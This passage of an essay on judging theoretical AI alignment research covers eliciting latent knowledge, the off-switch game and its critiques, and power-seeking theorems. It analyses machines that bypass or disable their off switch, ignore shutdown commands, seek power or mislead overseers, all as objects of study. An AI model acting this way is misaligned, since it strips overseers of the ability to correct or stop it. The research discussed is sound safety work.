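Yudkowsky makes the general case for this method in an essay called *unbounded analysis*. He argues that people who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power don't yet understand what a solution has to do. His main example is again chess. Poe couldn't have started on the problem because he didn't have the idea of a search tree. Shannon described the full tree 47 years before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programmers still needed several new ideas in between, such as a method for skipping branches that can't affect the choice of move.

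An ideal solution also gives people something definite to criticise. Yudkowsky considers AIXI a turning point for that reason. Hutter specified the agent completely, so for the first time people could point to an exact design and say how its goals would differ from what its designers wanted. The essay also describes the method's classic pitfall: nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test would expose are more likely to go unnoticed.

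In an email that Soares published with his comments on the 2016 reviews, Yudkowsky described the stages he expected a problem to go through. People begin with a joke, for example that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI system's off switch. Then someone realises that nobody knows how to design a system that is indifferent to whether people press the switch. Later, someone solves the problem for a system with unlimited computing power. Much later, someone finds a solution that works with the machine-learning techniques developers are using by then.

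Yudkowsky considered the first proposal for making a system indifferent in this way a lot of progress, even though it completely failed. A student who has seen it knows to avoid the same mistake. He also expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are unsolved.

A funder can use the stages to ask which one a project has reached and what would move it to the next. But a problem won't necessarily reach the next stage. Chess programs improved partly because people could play against them and see them lose.

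Recent AI also gives a reason to doubt that a problem has to pass through the idealised stage. Nobody wrote down an ideal program for holding a conversation, but developers got systems that can do it by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Yudkowsky could reply that this is what worries him, because developers can build these systems without understanding them. The real disagreement seems to be over how dangerous that lack of understanding is. Someone who thinks developers could make a system trustworthy by testing and correcting it has much less reason to fund idealised theory than someone who thinks there may be only one chance to get it right.

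### Problems that may describe no real system

Theorists can also idealise a problem by asking for a solution that works in the worst case. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice gives up on in Wentworth's story, is the best-known example. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, posed it in 2021 with a story about a diamond in a vault.

An AI system runs the vault's defences and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look normal, but the system might contain information showing that the diamond was gone. The owner therefore wants to train an extra component, the reporter, to use the system's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

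The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. A reporter that honestly translates the system's knowledge will do well on those cases, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give different answers only when the video fools people, and those are the cases the owner cares about.

In the worst-case version, one researcher proposes a training method and another tries to describe a possible AI system for which it would produce the wrong reporter. A single such system is enough to reject the method, even if nobody expects anyone to build it. This approach lets researchers reject a bad idea in an afternoon without running an experiment, and a method that survived every challenge would work whatever future AI turned out to be like.

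The drawback, as Wentworth's commenter pointed out, is that the problem may no longer describe any real system. Researchers might reject a method because of a counterexample that training would never produce, even though the method would have worked on every model anyone ever trained.

Cryptographers have good reason to plan for the worst case, because attackers look for it. Alignment researchers have the same reason only if something is looking for the worst case in an AI system. Ordinary training will produce a bad reporter if that is easier to learn than a good one, but it doesn't search for the worst case. A very capable system that tried to hide something would be much more like an attacker. So the worst-case version of the problem seems reasonable for research on systems that might deliberately mislead their overseers, but it is probably too strict for current models that make unintentional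 mistakes.

Theorists can make this harder to judge by changing which kind of system they mean partway through an argument. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in his talk slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, whether researchers move too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. If a theorist defends an assumption because a superintelligence would satisfy it, the behaviour of a current chatbot is weak evidence for the theorem, and vice versa.

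### When proofs cost little

Until recently, proving theorems took so much effort that it was natural to judge formal work by the difficulty of its proofs. AI has since reduced that effort. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the AI output needed to find them at roughly $2,000.

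On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 of the about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model, or roughly 9%. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000.

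A hard theorem is therefore no longer much evidence of the ability of the people who present it. Suppose a funder thought that a strong research group had a 50% chance of proving a hard theorem in a given year and a weak group had a 5% chance. Such a theorem would multiply by ten the odds that the group was strong. If AI raises these chances to 90% and 80%, the same theorem multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so the funder has to judge the group by something else, mainly its choice of problem.

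In a 2016 email, Yudkowsky wrote that wherever MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, its researchers were grasping at complicated results because they were still confused. He expected the techniques people could use in a safe AI system to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long.

A result can also be important to mathematics without bearing on the risk. One of the October results was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Leech and colleagues consider it unprecedented but list its practical value as "none".

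The release was also a very pure example of the specification gap. About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The match was easy to check for the result about prime numbers, because its statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library.

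Alignment theorists start from a worse position. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, urged them to prepare for AI mathematicians by writing formal definitions and making lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each. Its author then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that it lacked most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and standard notions of computational complexity. Unlike those objects, "deception" and "accepting being switched off" don't have agreed definitions even on paper.

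In March 2026, David Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research was getting stuck on turning fuzzy concerns into precise questions. He divided research tasks into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Africa expected |
|---|---|---|
| A. Carrying out a specified task | Running an experiment to a plan, or proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Nearly full automation of most alignment tasks within 6–12 months, with well-defined mathematical work perhaps 6–12 months behind experimental work |
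| B. Open-ended technical work | Finding a new proof strategy | Fast improvement, though mathematics and theory may lag |
| C. Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice the speed with AI as a brainstorming partner, but no big change within 18 months |
| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

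He noted that his team, by its own account, hadn't found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas. He recommended that funders pay for categories B and C and stop paying for A.

His forecast for mathematics was too cautious, since AI was solving long-open problems within five months. That is a reason to trust his forecast for formalisation less too, and he called the numerical evidence on that category thin. He also said that a better way of checking claims about alignment might prove him wrong. Lean checks a proof but leaves people to decide whether the statement fits the worry, so it isn't such a method.

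In a 2026 discussion called *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher in the field wrote that AI models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a proof. The researcher found them almost always useless for anything novel, where they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. This supports Africa, but it is one team's experience and predates the October release.

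### Whether AI mathematics favours safety

Some alignment researchers argued in 2026 that AI's rapid progress in mathematics is good news. They thought AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. If so, there should be a period in which people can prove things about AI models faster than the models become more capable. Guarantees are most valuable if alignment turns out to be hard, and they become easier to obtain as proofs become easier to produce. On this view, the field mainly lacks good specifications, and organisations that can use large amounts of computing to produce mathematics relevant to safety.

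*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) made a related argument in late November, three days after the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Snider thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the real world without help. But he agrees with more pessimistic writers that models capable of such leaps in mathematics will soon make similar leaps in AI research. If they do, the useful period before AI can act that widely on its own may be short.

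The most damaging reply is that answering the questions people can now state precisely in mathematics would, in hardly any case, do much about the danger. For most scientific and philosophical problems, getting to a precise mathematical question is most of the work. The person who made this reply added that economists and physicists also have very few precise problems whose solutions would excite them. One important and tractable problem would be enough to change the situation, but nobody knows how to find one systematically.

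Optimists reply that faster proofs also help with formalisation, because a theorist who proposes a definition can learn its consequences within hours, discard it and try another. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument for expecting theory to speed up. But faster proofs help only if the theorist can recognise a bad consequence, which means remembering the original worry. A theorist who takes each new question from the last theorem can now drift away from that worry much faster than von Neumann imagined.

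One AI safety company has already tried to use AI mathematics in this way. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a researcher at the startup Resolution had AI agents translate a famous theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean. If a shape has sharp points or crosses itself, the theorem shows how to replace it with a smooth one. The theorem matters for singular learning theory because the settings of a neural network that fit the data equally well can form shapes with sharp points or crossings, and the geometry of these shapes affects how the network handles new data.

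The researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan. The agents then produced roughly 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution says it has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and that a better understanding of the theory will let it shape how models learn.

This is evidence that a small company can now afford mathematics that was previously out of reach, but weaker evidence that cheap proofs reduce the risk. Heisuke Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964, so the agents weren't solving an open alignment problem, and the benefit Resolution reports so far is more theory. The company still has to show that its theory captures something developers need to control.

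### Questions that test a formalisation

Most ways of getting this step wrong leave signs that a careful reader can find before anyone proves anything.

**Does a trivial solution satisfy it?** In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the Good Regulator Theorem, which people often take to show that anything able to control its environment must contain a model of it. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, points out that the model can be trivial. On a simple task, a system that always takes the same action may succeed without predicting anything. A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this by requiring the agent to do well on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks. Such an agent must contain a good estimate of how its environment responds to its actions, at least if it observes the environment fully and acts without randomness.

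*Unbounded analysis* has an example closer to alignment, the problem of how an AI system could safely build a successor. The problem is easy if the system can simulate its successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the system. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a requirement that covers what the easy solution left out. Here, the system must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. He adds that a paper that was too easy to write is a warning sign. That sign is less useful now that AI can write a difficult-looking paper in a few hours.

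A proposal can hide its main difficulty in an undefined term. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who plans a chess program that picks moves by their "ideal goodness", and who discovers only after coding the board and pieces that nobody has said how to calculate it. A theorist can find such a gap sooner by trying to write the program on a whiteboard, assuming unlimited computing power but leaving no part unexplained.

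To explain why reasoning under logical uncertainty matters, Soares once described the whole AI problem as taking a function *f*, which gives the goodness of the universe for each action the system might take, and finding an action that makes *f* large. The description works for that purpose, but it would fail this test as a statement of the alignment problem because nobody can write down *f*.

**Can a dangerous system pass, or a safe one fail?** The reasoner that is wrong for a trillion days satisfies the logical induction criterion, so the criterion can't be a standard of safety. AI that does mathematics at low cost should make such examples much easier to find.

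**Which simplification would the researcher refuse?** Before the 2016 reviews, Soares predicted that people would fault one of MIRI's papers for not using standard simplifications, and said that most of those simplifications would break the connection with the problem MIRI was trying to study. He may have been wrong, but he was judging the mathematics by whether it still addressed the worry about AI. A researcher who would accept any simplification that makes the proof easier has probably lost track of that worry.

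**Would a solution change what any developer does?** A funder can ask the researcher who would do something different next week if a correct solution arrived tomorrow. If eliciting latent knowledge were solved, developers would ask their models whether anyone had tampered with the test results, and would have a reason to believe the reply. MIRI did solve logical induction, and the main next step was more theory. By this test, eliciting latent knowledge is the better problem, even though its central idea, what a system "knows", is much less precisely defined.

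## Checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold in real systems

A formal problem can capture a worry well and still lead to a theorem that holds only for machines nobody will build. That doubt, about link A, was the main reason for Dewey's low estimate of MIRI's theory. Theorists at least have to state their assumptions, so a reviewer can go through them in order:

1. List the assumptions. Some are in the theorem itself and others are in the definitions, where a word such as "rational" or "optimal" can assume a great deal.
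2. Find out which ones the proof needs. For each assumption, find the step that uses it, or drop it and look for a counterexample.
3. Weaken the necessary ones one at a time. The conclusion may survive, fade gradually or reverse.
4. Compare what remains with systems as people build them.

The last step depends on what the theorem is for. If it is a prediction about systems that other people will build, its assumptions must hold in those systems without anyone working to make them hold. A theorem meant to guide design only needs assumptions that builders can make true. For example, an engineer can design a bridge assuming steel of a certain strength, as long as the bridge is then built with steel that strong.

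Two results about whether a machine would let people switch it off make good test cases because researchers have spent years challenging their assumptions.

### The off-switch game

An old argument holds that a capable machine will resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a kind of machine to which this doesn't apply. Their machine is considering an action on a human's behalf. The action is worth some amount U to the human, possibly a negative amount, and the machine is unsure what U is. It has three choices:

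- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or presses the off switch, for 0.

The machine's objective is to do whatever is best for the human. If the human knows U, the action's value to her, and judges perfectly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. This is at least as much as the machine could achieve by acting without deferring or by switching itself off, for the same reason that free information never hurts someone who uses it rationally. Deferring is strictly better than both if the machine's probability distribution for U includes both positive and negative values.

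Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20. Acting then has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action if U is +10 and stops it if U is −20.

We can weaken the assumption that the human judges perfectly. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This falls to zero at e = 3/7, so deferring remains the best choice until she is wrong about 43% of the time. Above that error rate, the machine switches itself off instead of overriding her, which makes it useless but safe.

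A more confident machine tolerates much less human error:

| Machine's probability that U is +10 (otherwise −20) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best | Machine's choice beyond that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | Switch itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% | Act |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Any error at all | Act |

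The last row is an instance of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' corollary that a machine certain of U has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. They didn't think this was always bad. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want to give the toddler an off switch.

The table also shows a weakness in the third step of the procedure. Moderate human error does no harm when the machine is uncertain, and a machine that is certain has no reason to bypass a perfect human, since acting and deferring are both worth 10. Someone who weakened only one assumption at a time might therefore decide that neither mattered much, but weakening both removes the incentive to defer. A reviewer should also test pairs of assumptions, at least where one seems to compensate for the other.

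Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to defer but, beyond a certain point, makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admitted that in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

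### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The proof also needs the machine's beliefs about U to be correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if the programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the game, in which a machine learns what a human wants by observing her.)

In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases the code contains a sign error, so the machine values the risky action at 2 or +54. Both values are greater than 1, so nothing the human does can make the machine prefer the safe action. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases the sign error coincides with the bad outcome and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5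 to her average result. She can never gain more than 2, so her average result is negative whatever strategy she follows.

In the earlier example, a machine that made the same mistake and read −20 as +20 would be certain that U was positive. It would then bypass any human it thought might err, even though the action would still be worth −2 on average.

Carey then supposed that programmers had hard-coded the machine to shut down on command. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does something else. She then earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown command works, the large loss returns.

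Two obvious repairs also failed. The first gives the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correctly programmed machine shuts down and never does anything useful. The second makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine would have expected from continuing to run from that point. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but it fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it, for example because the machine can reuse the button's hardware.

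This objection is serious because people want an off switch in case everything else has gone wrong, including the machine's understanding of what they want. The theorem's guarantee that the machine will defer holds only when that understanding is correct. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work despite large mistakes in the rest of the system. The machine would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

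*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a machine's readiness to overrule people in this framework is a feature or a bug. It is clearly a feature in the toddler's car and a bug in Carey's example, but the machine decides which situation it is in using beliefs that may be wrong.

### When neither side knows everything

Another, less obvious assumption is that the human knows everything relevant to U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that a machine may then have reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

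A small example shows why. A machine can install a program on an engineer's computer. Installing it is worth +10 if the program works and −30 if it breaks the computer. Only the machine knows whether the program works on every computer or just on new ones, and only the engineer knows whether her computer is new or old. Each possibility has a 50% chance.

If the machine always defers, an engineer with a new computer lets it go ahead. One with an old computer expects a payoff of (10 − 30)/2 = −10, so she presses the switch. Always deferring is therefore worth 5 on average. The machine can raise this to 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 by installing the program without asking when it knows the program works everywhere, and deferring otherwise.

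In this example, a machine that has exactly the engineer's goals will bypass her half the time. That is good for her if the machine is right about the program, but if it is wrong, as Carey's machine was, she has no chance to stop it. The machine here could share its information with her, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that simple ways of encouraging a machine to defer under partial information may backfire.

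More recent work has moved away from uncertainty as the main safeguard. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers machines that maximise a single stream of reward and may be able to tamper with it. Shutdown sets all later rewards to 0, while tampering sets them to a constant more than twice the largest reward the machine could normally earn. The paper proves that no single reward function can meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment with options like these. It proposes giving the machine several separate objectives in a fixed order of priority, so that the safety objectives rule out unacceptable actions before the machine considers its task.

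This is a more promising use of theory than another proof about the original game, because a builder can learn from it what to change. But Carey's question now applies to the safety objectives. If the programmers have specified one of them wrongly, its high priority makes the mistake worse.

Developers don't build today's language models with an explicit range of beliefs about U, so the off-switch theorem doesn't describe those models. It could still guide design, because builders could, in principle, give a machine uncertainty about what people want. But they can't guarantee that its beliefs will be right in every situation that matters, so they can't make this assumption hold through design alone.

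### Why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied machines with fixed goals that weren't specifically about helping anyone. They asked whether such a machine would avoid shutdown for most of the goals it might have.

They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

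The word "most" has an exact meaning in these theorems. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and these numbers can be reshuffled among the states. Avoiding shutdown "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, at least as many reshufflings favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: shut down, in room A or in room B. It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so the states it passes through on the way don't matter. If the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. The agent avoids shutdown in most cases because it can reach more final states by staying on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

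The general result applies to these patient agents when they can choose among several states in which to stay permanently. Optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of those states. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, optimal policies tend to avoid entering it. With only one alternative to shutdown, shutdown and avoidance may always tie, but with two or more, avoidance is strictly favored for some reward functions.

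In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. A later paper, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the bound from at least half of the reshufflings to at least three-quarters in a small example. An appendix to the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

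The "power" in the title is also a technical term, meaning roughly how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent is patient, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose either of two places to stay forever has a power of 2/3. Optimal agents don't always go to the state with more power. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but going to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

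In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner et al. acknowledged that agents often can't see everything in real tasks, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system will seek power. But they expected the main conclusions to generalise.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Optimality seems to be the assumption to challenge. In an online exchange with Turner, another researcher argued that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a very high level of skill, and that finding one for anything resembling the real world would take infinite computing power. Turner replied that physicists can learn something by treating a cow as a sphere and then adding the details. The critic answered that simple models aren't always useful, since some leave people understanding less than before.

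Turner and Tadepalli found that the proof does not need the agent to be optimal. It is enough for the agent to be "retargetable", which means that changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. An agent that picks the best of a few random plans can qualify, as can one that settles for a good enough result. They also dropped the assumption that the agent sees everything.

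In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) removed another assumption. Earlier theorems mostly dealt with agents that add up rewards over time, or with rather specific environments. Tarsney allowed any ranking of final outcomes and any finite sequence of choices and chance events, though his agents still maximise expected utility. He concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict much, because in many situations nobody can say which option gives the agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can have the one it likes best, whatever that is.

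| Assumption | Does the conclusion need it? | Is it true of trained systems? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy is optimal | No, by Turner and Tadepalli's later result | No |
| The agent sees the whole state | No, by the same result | Rarely |
| The agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time | No, by Tarsney's result | Unclear |
| The agent has more options if it stays on | Yes | Usually |
| Every reshuffling of a goal counts equally | Yes | No |

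The argument for real danger fails at the last row, because developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 versions of their work that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they thought it might be hard to find one that didn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A bigger problem is that the trained system may not have the reward function as its goal.

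### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to think this second problem undermined the whole approach. In the usual training methods, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network. That alone doesn't make the network seek reward, and it isn't enough to predict what the network will seek in a new situation.

In his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner attacked counting arguments more generally. One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. The number of possible functions that fit those 992 answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly every other problem wrong. Someone who counted functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, yet such networks succeed. Turner listed his own two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments.

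Turner has also written that he regrets every one of the thousands of hours he spent on the subject and sometimes fantasises about retracting one or both papers. He said he had been very wrong to dismiss the critic of optimal policies. Elsewhere he has said that he is still proud of the first paper and that the theorems have interesting implications for systems that plan with an internal goal. His regret isn't evidence against the theorems, but he gave reasons for it, and the addition example is a good one. The example implies only that counting is a poor way to find out whether training produces systems that accept shutdown, and doesn't suggest that training does so.

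*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the argument from optimal agents to trained ones. They argued that if an agent has learned some goal that fits its training, it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner objected that training doesn't seem to select goals at random from all those that fit. Defenders answered that people may be able to predict power-seeking without predicting the goal. Turner agreed that this followed from the assumptions but still thought the assumptions were improbable.

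Commenters on Turner's memo made two better replies. One said that some systems, such as game-playing programs that search through future moves, do optimise for reward, and that future AI may be more like them. Another asked about training a powerful system for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, until it learned to pursue specific results in general. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce it. So the disagreement is partly about which systems companies will build, and the theorems provide no evidence about that.

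The other reply was that if an AI system would be misaligned even with perfect learning, imperfect learning is very unlikely to make it aligned while leaving it highly capable. The commenter compared expecting otherwise to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the engineers' equations leave out some errors.

This is right if safe behaviour is a small target that random errors would nearly always miss, but the two sides disagree about whether the target is small. If training reliably favours systems that do roughly what people showed them, departures from the ideal theory aren't random errors. The theorem about reshuffled rewards can't settle the disagreement, because it treats all the targets alike.

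Turner gave up an argument that power-seeking is a danger, but he still takes the danger seriously. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, he suggests that AI agents might come to want power for its own sake as well as for its usefulness.

### What a theorem with false assumptions can still do

A theorem whose assumptions are false of every real system can still refute a general claim, expose a hidden premise or guide a design. The assumptions must meet different requirements for each use, so a reviewer should ask which use the researcher has in mind.

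A theorem's assumptions need the least checking when it is used to refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough, however artificial. The off-switch game refutes the claim that any rational machine has an incentive to disable its off switch. The power-seeking theorems refute an opposite claim, mentioned in the papers on both results, that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to want to survive. The two-room example is enough to refute that claim, and the general theorems show that such cases aren't rare, at least if every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally.

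Both results also exposed hidden premises, though in each case much of that work came later. Before 2016, people could discuss turning a machine off without asking how good the judgment of the person at the switch had to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made that premise explicit and showed how the required judgment depends on the machine's confidence. Carey added the premise that the machine has been given an accurate picture of what humans want, and the 2024 paper added the premise that the human can see what matters.

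In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs.

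He seems right. The bank example doesn't show that AI systems will have similar scruples, but anyone who says they won't needs evidence about the goals that training produces. *The Veto Variable* reaches a similar position from the opposite side of the debate. It treats power-seeking as proved or measured in several simplified settings, but leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

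Guiding a design is the most demanding use, and only the off-switch game has come close. It led to a specific proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn from their corrections. Objections to it led to other proposals, including Carey's small verified module and the ranked objectives of 2025. None of these is a working off switch for a very capable system. The power-seeking theorems seem to have given designers a reason to worry but nothing specific to build. Using them to forecast a real system's behaviour would require finding out which goals its training favours.

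## Tests a theory can face before dangerous systems exist

Nobody can check a theorem's assumptions against a system that doesn't exist yet, but a theory of very capable AI can still pass or fail smaller tests. The table lists five kinds of early evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence for the theory | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Researchers use it to predict something about current models that rival views don't predict | The prediction is wrong, or the theorists decide afterwards that either result would have fitted |
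| A method based on it beats simple baselines, such as rewording the prompt | A cheap method does as well once somebody has put similar effort into it |
| People outside the programme use its results | After several years only the theorists cite them, or outsiders try them and go back to what they did before |
| The theorists solve their open problems on the schedule they announced | The date passes, or they solve an easier problem in place of the original |
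| It makes concepts clearer | People who know the new definitions still disagree about which cases they cover, or nobody has changed a decision because of them |

A distinctive prediction comes first because it can distinguish the theory from its rivals. Suppose a funder considers a theory and a rival view equally likely, and an experiment produces a result that was 90% likely under the theory. If the result was only 30% likely under the rival, the odds become three to one in the theory's favour. If it was also 90% likely under the rival, the odds stay even.

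A successful method is slightly weaker evidence because it may work for reasons unrelated to the theory that inspired it. Adoption by outsiders is also imperfect evidence, since they sometimes choose a tool because it is fashionable. Solving problems on schedule shows that the researchers are competent, but not that anyone needed the solutions, and it shows less now that AI can easily prove hard theorems. Clarity is the weakest evidence because the people who report it are usually the ones who did the work. This is a problem for the deconfusion argument for MIRI's research, which values the work for the clarity it brings.

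The order isn't strict. A method that developers rely on every day would be better evidence than a correct prediction about a toy model.

### Whether agent foundations needs experiments

In August 2025 Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations* that experiments aren't relevant to the field, at least as Altair practises it. Altair compares questions about experiments to asking why one hasn't soldered up a prototype. What makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of, so a researcher can study agency with mathematics alone. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. Altair thinks current AI models don't show the phenomenon in question.

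Altair also thinks that researchers already have the information they need. They know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but they don't understand what follows from it. In Altair's view, decades of living among people and long discussions with colleagues have given them enough experience of agents. Altair mainly compares the problem to computer science. Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing about transistors, though Archimedes probably couldn't have. Much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the machines. Altair adds that cosmologists built a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try.

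This shows that people can work out the consequences of a good definition without running experiments, but not that they have one. Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Turing could at least compare his machine with a person calculating on paper. One of Altair's examples of an open question is what fraction of AI systems will come to seek the same intermediate goals, such as power. The answer depends partly on which goals training produces, which the power-seeking theorems left open.

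The cosmologists and nuclear physicists are weaker precedents than they seem, because both groups had plenty of data even without the one experiment that was impossible or too dangerous. Cosmologists' theories had to fit what they saw through telescopes. Physicists spent years measuring how neutrons split uranium before anyone detonated a bomb.

In a reply, an anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety similarly argued that researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can study humans, who are fairly intelligent and sometimes act as agents, and AI models, which they can question as often as they like. The commenter asked why anyone would trust a theory of agency's partial results about later systems if it explains nothing about humans or current models. Such a theory would need a sharp line between systems too simple for it to cover and systems to which it applies.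 The commenter also quoted Nate Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If the theory doesn't fit messy humans, it may not fit the first dangerous AI systems either.

In the reply, the commenter also pointed out some missing data. People behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and the commenter wanted agent foundations to explain which. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise. Many other intuitive ideas have resisted neat definition, and nobody knows whether agency is one of them.

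The commenter is right that outsiders have no reason to trust a theory that makes no claims about either current AI or humans, but the theory could still be true. It might hold only above some level of capability, in which case its supporters should be able to say roughly where that level is and why.

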